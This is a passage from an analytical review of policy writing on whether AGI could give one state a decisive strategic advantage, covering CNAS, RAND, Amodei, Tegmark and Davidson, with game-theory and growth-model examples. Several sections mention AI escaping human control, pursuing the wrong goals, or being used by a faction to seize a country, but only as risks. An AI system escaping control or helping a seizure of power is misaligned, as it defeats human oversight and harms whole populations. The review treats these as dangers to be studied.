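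The editors did not ask for a common definition of AGI, and the contributors supplied their own. The editors note that several contributors describe a competition to reach "an undefined AGI-enabled weapon capability". Because the weapon is undefined, a reader can't tell whether Fearon's objections apply to it. They would not apply, for example, to a cyberweapon that did not affect the missiles.

### The cost of converting AGI into power

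Jacob Stokes devotes most of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) to what AGI would do for its owner. He defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States or China would gain or lose from it. He does not predict when it will arrive.

Stokes's central argument is that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state must use it to produce wealth, power and influence, which requires the AGI to perform specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. Stokes thinks this conversion could sometimes be unworkable.

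Suppose an AGI plans supply convoys slightly better than an army's existing software but costs twenty times as much to run. The army would keep its software, and the AGI would add nothing to the army's power. Stokes's test compares AGI with specialised programs as well as people, so it also bears on whether general AI is necessary for each task or something simpler would do it more cheaply.

However, the test works better for civilian uses than for the most extreme weapons. A government that could disarm its main rival is unlikely to be deterred by the cost of the computers. The harder question is whether such a weapon would work.

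Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, which Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models for RAND.
2. More control over the information that people around the world receive.
3. New weapons and other military tools.
4. AI that pursues the wrong goals on a large scale or escapes human control.
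5. Political effects that follow from the technology's spread.

Influence over information resembles coercive leverage but doesn't require a threat. If people abroad got most of their news and advice from one country's AI systems, that country's government might be able to shape what they wanted. Stokes recommends that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy.

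Loss of control and the political effects of AGI can also weaken a state. A country that built AGI first might be the first to lose control of one. Its society might also break down, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects. Aschenbrenner also fears loss of control, but he treats it separately from "decisive advantage", which he describes as a list of gains.

Stokes also considers the choices governments would face in four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Claims about a decisive advantage mostly concern the third phase, and they assume that it either lasts long enough to matter or never ends.

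Stokes wants the US government to prepare for both possibilities. It would run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. Stealing it would help only if China's lead were not already overwhelming. If the United States could catch up that way, the case for bombing Chinese data centres beforehand would be much weaker. A president would want to know which situation applied before ordering the bombing, but the evidence might not be available by then.

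Stokes warns that the phases may also blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". If they are right, "the first state to build AGI" may not refer to any particular state. For example, American systems might overtake people at law and programming in the same year that Chinese systems overtake them at engineering, and it could remain unclear for decades which country was first.

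Matan Chorev, Mitre's successor as director of RAND's work on global risks, also doubts that the great powers will easily turn AI into dominance. He points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that they will still depend on others for resources, parts and markets. But he expects the gap between them and emerging powers to grow, because no emerging power has the chips, capital, talent and energy to develop the most advanced AI. The same technology could therefore give the United States a large advantage over Brazil and hardly any over China, yet writers who call an advantage "decisive" seldom specify which countries it would be over.

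CNAS's publications don't all describe the same AGI. CNAS (2025), published in December, describes it as a system that matches or exceeds human experts and might improve itself into superintelligence before people noticed. It attributes the new race to a worry that whoever gets there first could gain "a strategic and permanent advantage". The duration is clear, but "strategic" could mean military, economic or diplomatic.

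### First-mover advantage as a number

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) uses game theory to describe the race, starting with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage the other whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage.

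To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each state gets 5 points if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 6 and leaves the rival with 1. Sabotage therefore earns a state one point more whether its rival cooperates (6 instead of 5) or sabotages (2 instead of 1).

Root then adds a destabilising wonder weapon to the invented example. The state that builds it first could gain 10 points, and the other could lose 10. If both states cooperate or both sabotage, each has an even chance of building it first, so the weapon doesn't change their expected scores. But if sabotaging a cooperative rival raises a state's chance to 80 percent, the saboteur can expect to gain 6 points from the weapon and the rival to lose 6. Sabotage is now seven points better than cooperation instead of one.

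This explains why Root finds that wonder weapons make the race less stable. But the 10 points could stand for almost anything, such as a year of superiority in cyberspace, the destruction of the enemy's nuclear forces or control of the world's chip market. Governments would behave differently in each case. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent could threaten to use it first, an option that a state about to lose a market does not have. If the prize were a cyberweapon, the loser's missiles might deter the winner from using it fully, in which case the prize would be worth much less than 10.

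The number also doesn't reflect how long the advantage lasts. Players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. A permanent advantage removes that possibility, since the loser can no longer retaliate effectively. Root finds that repeating the game makes competition worse, contrary to the usual textbook lesson. This result would make sense if a lead won in one round carried over into the next.

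Root also adds pre-emptive strikes, which make the outcome even worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and AI that departs from human intentions. The states might then agree to stop AGI from spreading. The model's most hopeful result therefore depends on dangers that neither player can escape by winning, and a government that thinks it can contain them will see little reason to cooperate.

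An earlier RAND model, presented as "mathematically neutral", weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Because these are perceptions, two governments could play this game with quite different payoffs in mind, and neither would know the other's. The model also does not specify what the benefit is. RAND's newsletter, summarising such a study for a wider public, described each country as afraid that slowing down could give the other "a decisive edge", but did not explain what the edge would decide.

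### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller, who blamed the race on the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage, want the United States to prepare for a long and uneven transition. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their proposal, Mueller compares the transition to "shooting the rapids". Speed isn't enough in rapids, as it is in a regatta, because the boat also has to stay upright on a current it doesn't control.

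They use "AGI" loosely to mean AI considerably more advanced than today's that matches or beats people at a fairly wide range of functions and can improve itself with little human help. Mueller says they are "not particularly wedded" to any definition. Most of their argument would apply equally to several systems that together had similar capabilities. The definition can be vague because their strategy doesn't depend on identifying the moment when AGI arrives.

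The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Americans feared a surprise attack that would destroy their bombers on the ground. By the late 1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, and neither had to make its gravest decisions in minutes. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, says this made the system better able to withstand errors, and he wants the same for AI. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They would not try to change the pace of AI progress. Mueller also signed the RAND criticism of sabotage threats.

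Frelinger and Mueller's strategy works only if a rival's lead falls short of allowing a disarming strike, or at least grows slowly enough for defences to keep pace. If China could disarm the United States within a week of building AGI, resilient data centres would be of little use. If China gained two years of better drones and hacking tools, the United States might lose ships or territory in a war but would survive and could catch up.

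They also say their strategy is right whatever course AGI takes. That seems too strong, because a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to build countermeasures. They could reply that nobody would have much of an answer in that case, and that racing to prepare for it makes the other cases worse.

The Cold War nuclear balance became calmer because the Soviet arsenal, like the American one, could survive an attack. Similarly, if China also learns to withstand a rival's lead in AI, the United States will gain much less from being ahead. Supporters of American leadership may not like this, but Frelinger and Mueller would consider it a success because both countries would have less to gain from winning the race.

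### Freedom of action

A RAND paper of September 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, leaves open whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, its main recommendation is "Freedom of Action", meaning that the government should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody yet knows which strategy will prove right. Clark (2026) summarises seven candidate strategies from the paper in *Import AI 473*.

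| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress everyone else's |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with others, including China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
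| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition produce safety along with useful AI |

The RAND researchers say the choice between them depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to develop, whether people could live stably alongside advanced AI, whether states could agree on restraint, whether one state could suppress another's programme, and whether a single actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

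Unlike most of the RAND and CNAS texts, this paper gives some idea of what the advantage would allow. If the advantage is impossible, "no single actor can leverage AI to dictate global terms". Dictating global terms is close to Bostrom's world domination, although a state could do it by disarming its rivals, threatening them or controlling something they all needed. Those methods would work on different countries and last for different lengths of time.

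The researchers also recognise that winning an advantage isn't enough. A unilateral strategy may be sensible if the advantage is achievable and the United States judges that it can maintain its dominance. A state that couldn't shut down foreign programmes would probably lose its advantage as rivals caught up. The dominance strategy therefore depends on both winning the advantage and keeping it, while advocates of racing usually argue only about whether it is achievable.

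Treating decisive advantage as either possible or impossible makes it easy to miss the cases in between. AI might let the United States defeat any army in the field for five years without ever letting it threaten Russia's nuclear forces. The United States could then dictate terms to some countries on some subjects. This kind of subnuclear dominance is likely enough that a strategy for keeping options open should include it. A government that gained it might wrongly conclude that it could dictate terms to everyone.

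Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy already, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seat belts, headlights or brakes. The case for acceleration doesn't depend on a decisive advantage being possible, since its supporters believe that restricting AI is more dangerous than developing it. Keeping the other options open would cost much more. The RAND researchers want tools to monitor the most advanced AI at home and abroad, ways to verify agreements, reformed security institutions and emergency plans.

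## Amodei's coalition of democracies: advantage as leverage

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a way for a coalition of democracies to dictate terms to autocracies without conquering them. He calls it the "entente" strategy and describes it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

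Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei hopes this would give it "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would use that AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits, offered to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Like Aschenbrenner, he compares the offer to Atoms for Peace. Eventually the worst adversaries would be isolated and would do better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a stronger opponent.

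The advantage Amodei describes is mainly coercive leverage. In Schelling's terms, the coalition could destroy an autocracy's army by brute force, but only the autocracy's government can decide to stop competing. The coalition would use its military superiority, which may mean only superiority on the battlefield, to persuade that government to stop.

The carrot and the stick would work on different countries. Kenya or Indonesia has little to fear from the coalition and might well join for new medicines and faster growth. A rival autocrat has less reason to accept, because the coalition's declared aim is to spread democracy, and he might lose office even if his citizens gained cures. The coalition would therefore have to rely mainly on the stick with the governments that worry Amodei most.

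### A country of geniuses

Amodei avoids the term "AGI", which he finds imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction and hype. He writes about "powerful AI" instead, which Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* treats as his name for what others might call AGI. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI".

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defines it as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. It can do whatever a person could do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can also run millions of copies, each working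 at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires far more than the definition of general AI in OpenAI's charter. It also differs from most definitions of general AI because it includes the number of copies and their speed, so a state that stole the model but had few chips would not have powerful AI. Chip controls therefore matter to Amodei's plan even if the coalition's laboratories can't keep their secrets.

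He has become more specific about how such a system would give a country power. In an interview about export controls with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, he said only that many very smart entities able to control anything virtual would be a source of power "in many different ways". In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. They might hack any computer system, design better drones and manufacture them faster, or advise a leader on diplomacy as a "virtual Bismarck". Some of these are direct uses and others are research uses. He added that if one country's military owned all the geniuses, fighting it would be like a war between mice and humans.

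### What a threat requires

The coalition's threat works only if an adversary knows what the coalition can do, believes the coalition would do it, and cannot wait until the danger passes.

Some weapons are easy to show an adversary. A coalition could fly ten thousand drones in an exercise and invite foreign officers to watch. A hidden way into an enemy's power grid is harder to reveal, because an enemy who knows enough to be frightened may also know enough to close it. The coalition could prove its ability by blacking out a city, but that would be an attack. A lead in research is even harder to display, since the adversary would have to be frightened of weapons that nobody has built.

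The bigger problem against a nuclear power is making the threat credible. In a footnote, Amodei worries that an autocracy could attack a democracy with drones and call its bluff, because it's unclear whether the democracy would respond with nuclear weapons. If the coalition threatened China with drones, it would be just as unsure whether China would respond with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders could count on fear of that response to keep the coalition from attacking.

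The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) challenges the common claim that a nuclear advantage gave states coercive leverage in four crises: the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. If a much larger nuclear arsenal brings little leverage, better drones might bring little too. But a threat to use drones is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, because a state can use drones a few at a time, against a radar station or a ship.

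The hardest condition for this plan to meet is that an adversary can't outlast the threat. Amodei thinks denying chips to autocracies can delay them by a few years at most, because they will then make their own. If powerful AI came late in that period, the coalition would have used up most of its lead before it had anything to threaten with. If it came early, the coalition might have two or three years to build its weapons, demonstrate them and negotiate. A government that has been in power for decades could try to wait that long.

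Amodei's coalition would want much more from China than not attacking, and endurance matters even for the easier task of deterring an attack. The Hoover Institution, summarising a book by Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem, argues that technological superiority doesn't deter by itself and that China must also see it can't win a long war.

### Could 1991 be eternal?

Amodei writes that, optimistically, his strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and many people hoped that liberal democracy had prevailed for good, an idea associated with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

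The end of the Cold War is quite a good precedent for a strategy of leverage, because the Soviet Union stopped competing while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the West didn't need a disarming strike. It is unclear how much of this the West caused, since the Soviet economy was failing and several of its republics wanted to leave. Russia also kept the arsenal and was a rival again within a generation of 1991.

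A lead that may be temporary can bring a permanent result only if something keeps that result in place after the lead ends. Countries that take the bargain might become democracies and not want to go back. This would be lock-in by consent, much like the singleton by agreement that Bostrom allows for.

The other possibility is that the lead keeps growing. In January 2026 Amodei described a "runaway advantage", in which the self-improvement loop that Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion lets the leader pull further ahead. He raised it as a danger, and wanted to make sure that an authoritarian country doesn't enter the loop first. But the loop would also favour a democracy that entered it first. The coalition could then stop worrying about whether China would make its own chips, and it would hardly need a bargain. Its leverage would have become permanent lock-in, but this outcome depends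 on a claim about self-improving AI, not on carrots and sticks.

Either way, an "eternal 1991" would require the coalition to stay together and its members to remain democratic. A few members would probably own most of the data centres and could put pressure on the rest. Amodei also fears that democratic governments could turn AI weapons on their own citizens, because a drone army needs so few people to run it.

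### Which parts need general AI

Denying chips to a rival requires export licences, customs officers and cooperative allies, but no AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic benefits commercially from measures that hold back Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

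The coalition could also offer chips as an incentive, since a country that wants them badly might make concessions to get them. Amodei rules this out for China, and compares selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The coalition would therefore offer its main rival medicines and economic growth but withhold chips, which that rival most wants from it.

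Some of the military advantage could come from specialised tools, such as better versions of the software that already flies drones. In Amodei's account, the broader system would coordinate drone swarms across the world and do the research that makes one country's drones far better than another's.

Cyber weapons are a more awkward case for him. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence. He also expects powerful AI only if progress continues for another year or two. So by his own account, a strategically important capability arrived before powerful AI did. But Mythos is a general-purpose model, so its example doesn't show that a program trained only for hacking would have done as well.

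The carrot probably depends more on general ability. Specialised AI can help discover drugs, but Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and only something on that scale seems likely to change a hostile government's foreign policy. Even then, the coalition might struggle to withhold the benefits. Foreign chemists can copy a drug once it is on sale, and the coalition would lose sympathy elsewhere if it refused a cancer cure to the citizens of an unfriendly country.

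Amodei makes one explicit claim of necessity, that defences against an autocracy's AI "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI", because a country without it couldn't match the quality or quantity of the enemy's drones or outwit its hackers. The obvious exception is the nuclear deterrent, which North Korea maintains with almost no AI industry. Amodei doubts that deterrence would hold, since powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that only powerful AI can protect a country.

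### Tegmark's tool AI

Tegmark objects to the plan's call for "scaling quickly" because he believes AI companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose if either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. If the coalition raced, he argues, China would almost certainly race too, and both would neglect safety. He expects the result to be an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother rather than an eternal 1991.

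He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a lower standard than Amodei's "country of geniuses". If he is right about control, the coalition could lose control of its AI before gaining the superiority it was racing for.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the AI research that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers must. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press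 other countries to follow. He argues that both would end up far richer than if one of them had gained control of the whole planet.

Tool AI and Amodei's coalition offer different kinds of security. In a reply to a reader, Tegmark says the two countries would presumably stay in a state of mutual assured destruction, with neither tempted to conquer the other. That would satisfy someone who mainly fears invasion, but it would give democracies no new leverage over autocracies and do nothing for people living under them. A program that reads every citizen's messages for signs of disloyalty is specialised and obeys its owner, so it would fit Tegmark's definition of a tool, though a safety standard might still forbid it.

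Several readers who replied to Tegmark defended racing or doubted his alternative. One complained that "tool AI", as he defines it, means little more than safe AI, which leaves the hard part undone. Another pointed out that it's easy to show people can control AlphaFold, which works in a very narrow field, but much harder to do so for the general assistants that customers want. A third noted that a tool could help someone build AI that isn't a tool. Tegmark answered that companies should have to prove their products controllable, and that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants.

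Tegmark's claim about self-interest is easier to challenge, because a government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while pursuing AGI in a secret military programme. If Washington suspected Beijing of doing this, it would face the calculation that led Katzke and Futerman to emphasise verification. Tegmark replies that neither government would want to disempower itself once it understood the danger, but governments may still disagree about how large the danger is.

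The disagreement probably depends on whether one fears losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule, as a reader called Noosphere89 pointed out. Tegmark answered that even someone who thought authoritarian rule much more likely would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. His argument holds if losing control is close to certain, but at a 5 percent risk, someone who expected a worldwide dictatorship otherwise might reasonably disagree.

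Amodei's position in January 2026 falls between these. He accepts that AI could escape control but denies that first principles show this to be inevitable, or even probable. He also argues that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would continue. In a later post, Tegmark describes people who reason this way as a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because they think someone will build it anyway.

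### From a bargain to a slower race

*The Adolescence of Technology* is much darker than *Machines of Loving Grace*. The advantage Amodei now describes in most detail is that of an enemy state using drones, surveillance and propaganda to build a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He also points out that preventing world conquest wouldn't be enough, because autocracies that held each other in check could still lock in their rule at home, like Aschenbrenner's dictator.

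His proposed defences against this danger include chip controls, military and intelligence help for democracies, limits on their use of AI at home, and an international taboo on the worst abuses. They don't include an offer to share AI's benefits with autocracies that make concessions. Instead, a coalition with predominance in powerful AI would be able to "contain" autocracies. Containment is easier than the 2024 bargain because it doesn't need their agreement, but the coalition would have to maintain it for as long as the autocracies lasted. He also mentions a stronger view, that people can't accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. An autocrat who thought the coalition held that view would have no reason to make concessions, since none would let him stay in power.

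According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June essay similarly presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and allowed only a slight moderation, in which democracies would use part of their lead to build more carefully. By September he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One of his reasons is that AI has been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Alberto's newsletter commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the essay's three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies,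 coordination among laboratories in democracies and, eventually, some coordination that includes China.

China thus becomes a possible partner, though Amodei still regards it as a threat. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, notes that Amodei refers to the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and argues for keeping export controls. Those talks are a very different precedent from 1991, because they limited the arsenals of two superpowers that both expected to go on competing, and neither had to give up its system of government. In this version, a lead mainly provides time for safety work and a stronger position in negotiations.

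Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Amodei's January list of drones, submarine detection and cyberattacks partly answers the last question, but it gives little indication of how large a lead each would take, which a negotiator would need to know before deciding how far it was safe to slow down.

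Neither government has welcomed the idea. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Export controls also make agreement harder. They give the democracies room to slow down, so Amodei can't easily trade them away. But if the controls stay in place, China has less to gain from an agreement, and it could spend the pause building its own chips.

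## Outgrowing the rest of the world: advantage as economic dominance

The coalition Amodei proposed in 2024 needed its adversaries to accept a bargain. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether a leading country could succeed without their agreement. His paper *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage and looks for a route to it that involves no war and breaks no international norm. The leading country would grow until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

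Economic dominance usually has no end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count ordinary competition for wealth as a race, because a race needs a clearly defined goal and "there is no GDP race". A state that produced 99 percent of everything would arguably have reached such a goal.

Davidson calls his conclusions "lightly held". He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. His definition of AGI is more demanding than most because the AI must automate physical as well as mental work, which requires robots. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

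### How a head start widens

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Davidson gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one. If both double every 30 years, the American economy will still be about eight times as large in a century.

The limited supply of workers is one reason that growth doesn't keep accelerating. A country can use extra output to build more machines, but a new machine adds little when nobody is free to run it. If AI and robots could do the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would in turn produce more output. Davidson thinks this feedback loop, combined with those that already exist in any economy, would make growth faster and faster.

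Doubling both the workers and the machines roughly doubles output, so the new loop alone would make an economy grow at a high but steady rate. If two countries both had it, the ratio between their economies would stay the same. Growth accelerates because a larger economy can also employ more artificial researchers, whose discoveries make every worker and machine more productive, so the growth rate rises as the economy grows.

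The simplest equation with this property is dY/dt = Y², where Y is output and dY/dt is its rate of increase. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the percentage growth rate equals Y, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. It also follows that 1/Y falls by 1 per unit of time. An economy that starts at Y₀ therefore has 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − t, or Y = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t). Davidson draws his graphs using this formula with a constant that sets the overall pace.

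Suppose the leader's output starts at 1 and the follower's at 0.5. After 0.9 units of time, 1/Y has fallen from 1 to 0.1 for the leader, so its output is 10. For the follower, 1/Y has fallen from 2 to 1.1, so its output is about 0.91.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |

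Most of the change in shares comes late, so a rival watching only those would have little warning. The follower never gets poorer, and its output nearly doubles while its share of the total falls from a third to a hundredth. At time 1 the leader's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before land, energy or some other limit slows growth.

In this example the follower is always one unit of time behind the leader on the same curve, so the ratio between their outputs rises as growth speeds up. Forethought gives a more realistic version in a footnote. If the leader's economy is 50 percent larger and both grow at 3 percent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

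With a doubling every five years, the same 14 years would make the leader only about seven times as large, so the argument needs growth far beyond anything in the historical record. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Davidson (2021) used "explosive" for growth of more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in under three years. Aschenbrenner also thinks this rate is possible. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which counts against such a jump, but growth of the whole world economy has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years.

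### Trade, copying and the cost of secrecy

The equation treats each country as isolated, but Davidson accepts that countries trade and that the real unit is therefore a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded only with itself, the United States would be the follower. With starting sizes of 1 and 3 in the same equation, the American share falls from 25 percent to less than 5 percent in 0.3 units of time.

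A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could get it there, citing Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would become 8 to 3, giving the United States about 73 percent of world output. For China, a ratio of 1 to 4 would become 8 to 4, or two thirds of world output.

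This is a loose analogy. A share can grow eightfold only from a small base, which Britain had and the United States does not. He has to apply the factor to the ratio because eight times the US share of 25 percent would be 200 percent. His stronger point is that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs, and chips are the hardest to make alone. The chip industry depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover ASML's know-how. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year or faster, a government might consider that loss small. But he assumes that the damage would be equal across countries, and a leader whose workforce ran on chips might suffer more than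 its rivals from losing ASML.

Davidson finds the objection about copying fairly convincing. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions that others have paid for, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the 20th century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model, a single graph of performance against computing power made similar systems much easier for others to build.

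Copying weakens the most important part of the argument, because the acceleration comes from discoveries. If every country could use each discovery at once, all of them would speed up together, and a country with half the leader's output would still have half as much a century later. To pull ahead, the leader has to keep its discoveries at home, so its government must stop its companies from selling their best products abroad.

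Davidson doubts that a government would manage this. If the United States had the best AI, German factories, machines and workers would be worth much more with American AI directing them, and competing American companies would rush to sell it. The new robots would then be built in Germany, where other companies could take them apart and the government could tax the proceeds. For this reason, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large.

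He can imagine the necessary effort coming from a small faction that had used obedient AI to seize control of a country, or from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries had no access to AGI. The second group would be Amodei's coalition without the incentives for other countries to cooperate.

Such a bloc might not stay together. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared belief in democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent its regions from breaking away.

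Davidson debated the copying problem in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. A critic who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* argued that spying and imitation happen at human speed. If China were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a Chinese product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing.

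Davidson and the critic then realized that Davidson was assuming other countries also had fairly good AI, while the critic was assuming only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow for other countries to keep up. He was still unsure that robots and factories could double in less than three months, as they would need to for the leader to own most of the world's useful machinery before the others caught up in AI.

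Factories would also limit a single AI company that tried to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps a monopoly on the best AI for nine more months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month, to $512 trillion, to overtake it in time. He estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion. He later added that a company that had already been through an intelligence explosion might do much better.

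### Why growth needs general AI

Specialised tools might find submarines or intercept missiles, but they are much less likely to speed up growth across a whole economy. Suppose that every product requires many kinds of work, and that machines come to do 90 percent of it instantly and free of charge. Everyone can move to the remaining 10 percent, so output can rise tenfold. It then stops rising, because it is again limited by the number of people. If machines do 99 percent of the work, output can rise a hundredfold before reaching the same limit.

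A hundredfold rise would be enormous, but it would happen only once. Growth can keep accelerating only if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking towards zero. This limit is less strict if people can switch to products that need little human work. An AI that did all the research but still had to wait for human builders, electricians and inspectors would therefore raise growth much less than one that could also do their jobs.

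A system that can learn whatever comes up is a far more practical way to automate the last few percent of this work than hundreds of narrow systems, though these could in principle cover all of it. Much of any job consists of odd tasks that nobody would train a special program for, such as finding out why a delivery went to the wrong address. The claim that only general AI will do is therefore stronger for economic dominance than for any of the weapons in "Superintelligence Strategy".

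Outgrowing the rest of the world would require AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work, cheaply and about as well as people. The AI would not need to be brilliant. OpenAI's definition of AGI falls short of this because it covers only "most" paid work, and the remaining work would limit growth. A superintelligence without robots would also fall short until it had designed some and people had built them.

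### Electricity and the slow route to power

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect AI to change the balance of power much more gradually. In *Engines of Power* (2021), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology and list the three features by which economists recognise one: it keeps improving, it spreads into many uses in many industries, and it brings most of its benefits only after other things have changed to suit it.

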